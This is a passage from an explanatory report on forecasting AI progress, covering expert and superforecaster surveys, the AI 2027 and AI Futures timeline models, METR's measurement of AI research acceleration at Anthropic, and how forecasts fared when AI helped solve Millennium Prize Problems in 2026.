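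Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models. The median chance of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

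Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the actual result and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The forecasters changed their estimates in the direction they had said they would, but by less. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and learned that only 5.2% had. The forecasters' earlier answers implied that a drop from 25% to 5% would cut the risk by more than half, but their median estimate of the risk fell by only a third. The two changes aren't exactly comparable, because the imagined trial used newer models than the real one and the forecasters had seen each other's answers. A stricter test would compare each forecaster's stated change with their actual one.

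In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a fivefold gain in hands-on success only slightly more than doubled the estimate. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed, but it is odd that a condition based partly on a written test had the larger effect, because laboratory success is closer to the outcome being forecast. Written tests are popular conditions because they are easy to resolve, but the trial shows that a high score may be weak evidence of practical effects.

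### A monthly panel

The studies so far each asked a small number of people once or twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public new questions every month. Its members give ranges as well as central estimates. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped expert and public beliefs about the future of AI. In one of the first surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of several famous mathematical problems.

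*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the answers to the late 2025 questions, which concerned AI research because some experts think that AI that improves AI will cause an explosion of new abilities. The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies until 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert also expected leading AI companies' market value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.

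These forecasts are unconditional, so they do not show what the experts think automated research would cause. Some panel members expected little junior hiring because of AI, and others because of the wider economy. Asking each forecaster for two hiring forecasts, one assuming AI that succeeds at month-long research and one assuming no such AI, would show how closely that forecaster links hiring to that ability.

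### Tests that AI passed too soon

The same survey asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. However, there were only 15 of these problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that the four previous leaders had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones, so AI models as a group had advanced less than the jump in the best score suggests.

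*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports panel members' forecasts of METR's time horizon, here the length of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

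Some groups have been too cautious, but the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came close in their forecasts for two benchmarks. Most of them expected AI to progress quickly, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the best RE-Bench score at the end of the year was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%.

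The forecasters were accurate about how fast AI would improve but did worse on its effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if they did. Because that date assumes they will agree, the two answers together imply a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%. The chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

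### A question about other people's answers

In its first survey, the panel considered three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the progress made. The organisers first reported this mistakenly as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

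Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it by mistake if it isn't. The expert then expects 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% of the panel to choose "rapid". The organisers score answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

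The calculation also works in reverse. An expert who makes the same assumptions about the panel and answers 23% must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. Another expert might misread the question and answer 23% because they think rapid progress is 23% likely. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted making this mistake. No one can tell how many others did, so the answers cannot be converted back into probabilities.

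Two outside readers noticed the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. The organisers had a sensible reason for the wording, since anyone can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if experts still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The question about AGI in 2026 also depends on the panel's vote, but it asks for the probability that more than half will agree.

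One of the critics proposed asking respondents for both their own probability of rapid progress and a forecast of the vote. The same difficulty arises with the nine fusion engineers who were to judge how much sooner a plant had arrived because of AI, and the same remedy would work. Each forecaster could estimate the effect and also predict the engineers' median. The organisers could score only the prediction.

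## Scenario models of AI speeding up research

Builders of scenario models have to write down how each event changes the chance or speed of the next, whereas members of an expert panel can give a number without showing how they reached it. A computer then calculates what follows from the model. The oldest scenario modeling method grew out of a promotional game.

### Cross-impact analysis

In the mid-1960s Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed a game called Future for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card named a possible event, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. The back of the card listed which other events became more or less likely if it did. Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the idea into a computer program in 1968. The method is called cross-impact analysis, and *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) explains the steps.

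Experts estimate each event's chance of happening by a given year. They then go through every pair of events and estimate the new chance of one if the other happens. The program can work out the chances if the other does not happen. With the numbers from the earlier example, the table for research-capable AI and fusion looks like this:

| | Chance of the AI | Chance of fusion |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 40% |
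| If the AI arrives | – | 52% |
| If the AI does not arrive | – | 28% |
| If fusion arrives | 65% | – |
| If fusion does not arrive | 40% | – |

The program converts these chances to odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Fusion's odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 at the start and 0.52 / 0.48 = 1.08 if the AI arrives, so the AI's arrival multiplies them by 1.6. One play of the simulation then goes as follows:

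1. The program picks an undecided event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below its current probability.
3. It multiplies the odds of the other events by the matching ratios.
4. It repeats these steps until it has decided every event.

An event's new probability is the share of thousands of plays in which it happened. With only two events and consistent answers, the simulation returns the experts' original 50% and 40%. It becomes useful with more events, or when somebody changes an entry to test a policy.

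Suppose a government asks how guaranteeing the AI would affect fusion, and the analyst sets the AI's chance to 100%. The experts gave fusion a 52% chance if the AI arrived, but the simulation gives 46%. The program settles the two technologies in random order, regardless of which one the experts expect first. In half the runs it settles fusion first, at 40%, so the AI comes too late to help. Gordon's own example, about the chemical industry, has the same flaw. The experts gave declining returns on conventional research a 20% chance, or 5% if computers took over much of chemical research. When Gordon set the chance of that takeover to 100%, the simulation gave 13%, about halfway between.

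Like conditional market prices, the table doesn't show whether one technology causes another or is only a sign of it. Reading it as causal would wrongly imply that a government could get research-capable AI by building fusion plants.

Gordon acknowledged other weaknesses. Ten events require 90 conditional judgements and 40 events require 1,560, and he thought the experts might well tire before finishing. The method covers only pairs of events, though three together may have an effect that no two of them have. It also assumes that people judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, which Gordon called unproved. The strategy-game tests described earlier cast doubt on this assumption, since language models moved their forecasts more than twice as far as the new facts justified.

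Its best feature may be that it checks the experts' answers for consistency. If the AI has a 50% chance and fusion has a 40% chance, fusion's chance given the AI cannot be above 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. An expert who says 90% has to change one of the three numbers, and Gordon considered what experts learn from such corrections one of the main benefits.

### The chain of milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story of AI companies automating their own research. The forecasts behind it put the milestones in a fixed sequence to deal with the problem of order. The group now works as the AI Futures Project, and its later *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the milestones.

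- A superhuman coder does the work of a company's whole programming staff, as if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.
- A superhuman AI researcher makes all human AI researchers obsolete.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
- Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the typical professional, at virtually all mental tasks.

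The forecasters estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon for software tasks. With their median settings, it would arrive in January 2027 if the horizon's growth rate kept rising and in September 2028 if growth stayed exponential.

For each later step, they estimated how long today's human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI. They also gave each milestone a research speed multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than it would without it. If the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each equal share of the work, the step takes

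H × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) / ln(M₂ / M₁),

where H is the human-only time and M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers at the start and end. The table uses round numbers of roughly the size that the forecast used.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent researcher | 20 years | 25 to 250 | 3.8 months |
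| To superintelligence | 100 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2.0 months |

In the scenario, more than a century of human research takes less than a year, so the whole sequence could fit into 2027. If each speedup multiplier were half as large, the total would double from 10.5 months to 21. Nobody has data on how long people would need for the last step, because no one has done that kind of research.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later.

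### What the successor model changed

The AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts with a single model in December 2025. Its three stages cover the automation of coding, the automation of research taste and the self-improvement that follows. Research taste means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

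With Eli Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031 instead of January 2027. The group traced the five extra years to four changes:

- About two years came from giving early AI less credit for speeding up research. The old model had a bug that inflated these speed-ups, and it ignored the tendency of discoveries to get harder as the easy ones run out.
- About one year came from counting computing power for experiments as a limit on progress.
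- About one year came from expecting a company's computing power and staff to grow more slowly.
- About one year came from new estimates of other settings, mostly how fast the time horizon grows.

Lifland had suspected mistakes of this kind. When AI 2027 came out, the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he gave 2030 as his own to allow for unknown errors.

The group also changed how it modelled the final stage. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new one, if research taste is the only thing improving, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long in the median case. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

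| Doublings | Multiplier grows by | Each takes 0.7 times as long | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 17 months | 45 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 19 months | 13 years |

At 0.7, even an unlimited number of doublings would finish within 20 months, so a small change in this number can turn a gradual rise into an explosion. The group was unsure of the number. In 38% of the group's simulations, each doubling was quicker than the last, and in 17% the process was at least as fast as in AI 2027. The full model also runs faster than the right-hand column because companies keep adding computing power.

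The forecasts then moved earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so the wait for the Automated Coder is

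doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. A current uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and one of 4 would move it to September 2027. Each of the three then combined this method with extrapolations of time horizons and company revenue, and made their own adjustments.

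| Date of the Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using one model had medians more than two years apart, and their 90% dates differed by four decades.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

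If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. When a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. The whole then goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 3.6 times faster. A fusion programme with eight years of calculation and design and two years of construction would take 2.8 years instead of ten. Even if AI did its part instantly, construction would still take two years, so the programme could never go more than five times faster.

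That calculation assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part, but other models let more of one input partly replace another. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a formula from economics in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up ninefold for discoveries to come three times faster.

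| Speed-up of the part AI does | Whole, if 20% of the work cannot speed up | Whole, under the square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 times | 32 times |

The two assumptions give similar answers up to a tenfold speed-up but very different ones beyond it. Today's measurements therefore cannot show which is right, and whether an explosion is possible depends largely on which one is used.

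Some earlier models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, account for limits on each task. They divide research into many tasks and calculate progress from the share that AI can do and the computing power available. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, its median prediction is the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median is 2034.

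METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The model does not need full automation of coding or superhuman research taste to produce these results, so doubts about those two steps are not a reason to reject it.

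### Measured speed-ups

In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. A later trial pointed to a small speed-up, between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and the estimate probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

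Surveys give larger numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Value could plausibly rise less than speed, because people can use a fast tool to do things that were hardly worth doing. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, and Cotra reports informal estimates of about 12 by November. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

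METR (2026) reviewed one of these surveys and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. When the AI Futures Project used such figures in August, it responded to the general worry about bias by arguing that if staff always exaggerate to the same degree, the level is wrong but the doubling time can still be right. That holds only if the surveys are comparable, and these were not fully comparable because the 1.25 was the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was an average for a different group.

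METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the broadest measurement so far. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on an index of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

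METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. This is a causal estimate, and there is no comparable Anthropic without AI assistance to test it against. Outsiders will also find the share hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other causes have mattered at times. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which are a new kind of product and not a sign that AI is doing the research.

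Cotra showed why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of researchers. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If each normally provides half the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If software normally provides two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of two to three times, and squaring it gives labour four to nine times as fast. Because discoveries get harder as they come faster, she raised the present figure to about ten, close to what Anthropic's staff reported.

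The same company could therefore have a twofold speed-up in overall progress, a tenfold speed-up in labour and an eightfold rise in code written. A model can be compared with a measurement only if both describe the same kind of speed.

### The forecast revision of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They put the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

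All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research taste, staff surveys and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also selected only the AI Futures Model simulations that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later, because progress in the remaining simulations accelerated less steeply.

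Filtering simulations in this way produces a forecast conditional on the measurement being correct. Suppose METR would report a result like this in 90% of worlds where the speed-up is real and in 10% of those where it is much smaller. A forecaster who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise it to only 27%, while one who had given it 20% should raise it to 69%. The forecasters' strong reaction makes sense if they had already stopped trusting the 4%, and the size of their miss is a reason to distrust it. They looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion, so they were relying on its simulations before they knew how to fix it.

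Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR's result confirmed an acceleration that was already obvious. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Mowshowitz also stressed that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. By the arithmetic above, however, a bottleneck that limits research to five times its old speed would be hard to notice when research has only doubled in speed.

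### Objections and replies

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland accepted that a detailed scenario is less likely to come true than a vague one, but said the details give people specific hypotheses to work with. He added that AI 2027's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the timing was not an extreme case.

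The AI Futures Model is very complex, though admirably ambitious, according to the person who wrote METR's simpler model. Its developers concede that only some of its settings are based on data and that the rest are guesses. They argue that a model makes these guesses explicit, and anyone can change them on the project's website.

In August the AI Futures Project was encouraged that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's dates agreed even though he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results in advance. But the group also admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards settings that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his settings. Because the three methods rely on the same person's guesses, they are weaker evidence than three independent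 forecasts.

### What can be scored before the end

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but a detailed scenario includes many predictions that can be checked earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its start would take about 2 / 0.65 = 3.1 years.

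The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. The group also listed clear misses, including a predicted Chinese government drive to consolidate the country's AI projects.

A critic objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the 65% figure, while the speed-up of research had reached only 17% of its predicted level. The group said in August that part of the shortfall arose because it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. The objection matters for any model in which one technology speeds up another. A forecaster can be right about revenue, computing power and test scores and still be wrong about the size of the speed-up, so the speed-up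 is the most informative thing to grade.

The August forecasts could be graded this way within three months. If METR's estimate counts as the outcome, a forecaster who gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance gets a log score of ln 0.04 = −3.2, while one who gave it 30% gets −1.2. Organisers could ask for forecasts of the multiplier every quarter and name the group that would measure it.

It will take longer to distinguish the forecasters by their dates for the Automated Coder. If it has not arrived by January 2027, Kokotajlo and Halstead will each score ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 and Lifland will score slightly better, so the scores will barely distinguish them. If it still has not arrived by April 2030, Kokotajlo will score −2.3 and Lifland about −0.7.

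The group defines the milestone as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to code. No company is likely to face that choice, so to decide whether the milestone has been reached, a question writer would need a panel to judge what the company would have done.

Some measures of AI progress are also becoming less useful. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but argues that a more precise one with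 milestones along the way would have been better, and tries to supply those milestones.

Since August the AI Futures Project has also made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, the forecasts are in effect cancelled, as a conditional question is when its condition isn't met. The group has not said how much slowing would count, so if a technology arrives later than forecast, the forecast could be either wrong or cancelled. An organiser could set a threshold now, such as the passage of a law that caps training runs.

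The later multipliers are the hardest to check in time, because nobody can measure how much a superhuman AI researcher speeds up research until one exists. In the AI 2027 calculation, superintelligence arrives about six months after that.

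## Case study: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

We can already check some forecasts about AI and mathematics against results. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. People forecast when the others would be solved and how good AI would become at mathematics, usually as separate questions. In 2026 AI helped to solve two of the problems within eleven weeks.

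The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, or "blow up", after a smooth start. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. P versus NP, which remains open, is about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

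### Forecasts before the breakthroughs

In November 2025, 230 Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved will be solved by AI (isinlor, 2020). The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

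| Event | Forecasters | Forecast in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next problem | Metaculus, 230 | 38% |
| Anyone solves the next problem | Metaculus, 61 | September 2031 |
| An AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Metaculus, 20 | June 2035 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, 21 | December 2059 |
| P versus NP | Metaculus, 21 | September 2072 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve one by 2040 | Expert panel | 60% |

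Most of these forecasts concern one event at a time, but a small Manifold market, *Will the first valid proofs of the Collatz Conjecture*, concerns two. It pays out if proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, appear within 12 months of each other. In September 2025 the price was 45%. If the problems were unrelated and each had a 2% chance of being proved in any year, the chance of the second proof following the first within a year would also be 2%. A 45% chance requires the second problem to have a hazard of about 0.6 a year after the first is proved, 30 times the 2% rate.

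Only about a dozen people had traded, and the market's rules cancel it if nobody proves either conjecture by 2050. The price therefore applies only if at least one is proved by then, and in many of the futures where that happens, AI has become very good at mathematics. Still, the price suggests that some traders expected AI to solve several hard problems close together.

### The events of 2026

The first results were smaller. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

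On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations blow up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents took about 88 hours. An OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

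On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of further proofs at once. Sources differ even on how many. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706 significant results, while *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives 722 manuscripts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that gives 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

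On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, volunteers had certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they carried out four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
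2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

### How one result led to another

OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September because its researchers had heard rumours that somebody else had solved two Millennium problems. According to the timeline Willison quotes, the company then set its new model to work on all the open ones. The rumours concerned unpublished progress on Navier–Stokes by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI's agents reached their solution on 5 September.

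In the simple race model, one arrival speeds up another only after the first has happened. Here, the mere rumour that one team had finished led another to start work and publish first. A forecaster who knew that two teams were close should therefore have expected both results sooner.

The Riemann proof also drew on earlier AI work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's own timeline, which begins with one of OpenAI's announcements of 6 October and ends 41 days later with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Progress at one company thus contributed to a result at its competitor, and forecasts that follow a single laboratory would miss this contribution.

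It is harder to say how much AI changed each date. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that breakthroughs in recent years had already raised hopes of a solution. Buckmaster credits much of his success to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had taken steps towards a blow-up before AI was involved. People might have solved the Navier-Stokes problem fairly soon without AI.

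Bergal found a half-life of 117 years for famous conjectures, which would suggest an even chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only by about 2143. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and another mathematician announced it within hours of Alpöge's release. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, and readers using AI models soon reported problems in it. If the draft can be repaired, AI may have brought the proof forward by only a year or two.

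### Scoring the forecasts

The panel's 60% forecast scores well. AI at least substantially helped with both problems, so the Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the log score is ln 0.6 = −0.51. An expert who forecast 81% would have a log score of −0.21, and one who forecast 30% would have a log score of −1.20.

But a forecast of 60% by 2040 gets the same score whenever the event happens before the deadline. Assuming a constant hazard over 15 years, it implies only about a 6% chance in the first year, when the event happened. If the organisers had asked for yearly probabilities, as Lehmann recommends, a panel with those views would have scored ln 0.06 = −2.8.

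If the hazard is constant, the Metaculus dates also imply probabilities. The median of September 2031 for the next solution implies a hazard of about 0.12 a year, and so a 9% chance of a solution by the date of OpenAI's announcement. The median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis implies a hazard of 0.02 a year.

| Forecast | Chance given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
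| Panel: AI solves or substantially helps by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | −0.5 |
| Metaculus: any solution by 8 September 2026 | about 9% | 0.83 | −2.4 |
| Metaculus: Riemann by 20 November 2026 | about 2% | 0.96 | −3.9 |
| Superforecasters: another solution by the end of 2026 | 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |

The last row comes from a later Forecasting Research Institute survey that Williams reports. The Riemann forecast scored very poorly, but Bergal's historical rate of about 0.6% a year would have scored worse, at −5.1. Metaculus forecasters had already assumed that something, probably AI, would more than triple the historical rate.

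These scores exaggerate how badly forecasters do in general, because of the early-resolution bias described earlier.

### Why the Riemann forecasts moved so slowly

According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast date for resolving the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the proof came out. The forecast had moved more than 20 years earlier since November 2025, but it was still nearly a decade too late.

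One explanation is that forecasters did not treat progress on one problem as evidence about the others. Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 gives a 10% chance to a fast world, where each problem has a hazard of 0.5 a year, and a 90% chance to a slow world, where the hazard is 0.02. The chance of a Riemann proof in the next year is then 6%. Ten months later somebody solves Navier–Stokes, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. The forecaster should now give a 61% chance to the fast world and a 25% chance to a Riemann proof in the following year. By comparison, a median date of 2035 implies about 8% a year. A forecaster who treated the two problems as independent would not have changed the Riemann forecast.

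It was reasonable to doubt the link, however. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding steps, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The Jacobian result was a counterexample, a single formula that anyone could check, and the Navier–Stokes result was also a counterexample. If the Riemann hypothesis was true, as most mathematicians believed, it had no counterexample and settling it would require a proof.

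Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that in August Claude made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's October release included a result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. These two results probably account for much of the move towards 2035.

Another explanation is that many Metaculus forecasters do not return to update their forecasts. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Suppose five of nine forecasters entered 2045 in July and have not updated since, while the other four returned in October and entered 2029. The median is still 2045, but if one more person switches to 2029, it drops by 16 years. Platforms can reduce the problem by giving recent entries more weight or by publishing the median of forecasts made in the past month.

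Prices on another platform give some support to this explanation. In June 2026 Coinrithm, a website that collects market prices, listed a Manifold price of 42% for an AI program resolving the Riemann hypothesis before 2035. The Metaculus median of 2045 implies only about a 27% chance by then, even though Metaculus counted a proof by anyone. Manifold traders seem to have expected a resolution sooner than the Metaculus median, though their deadline was still years away.

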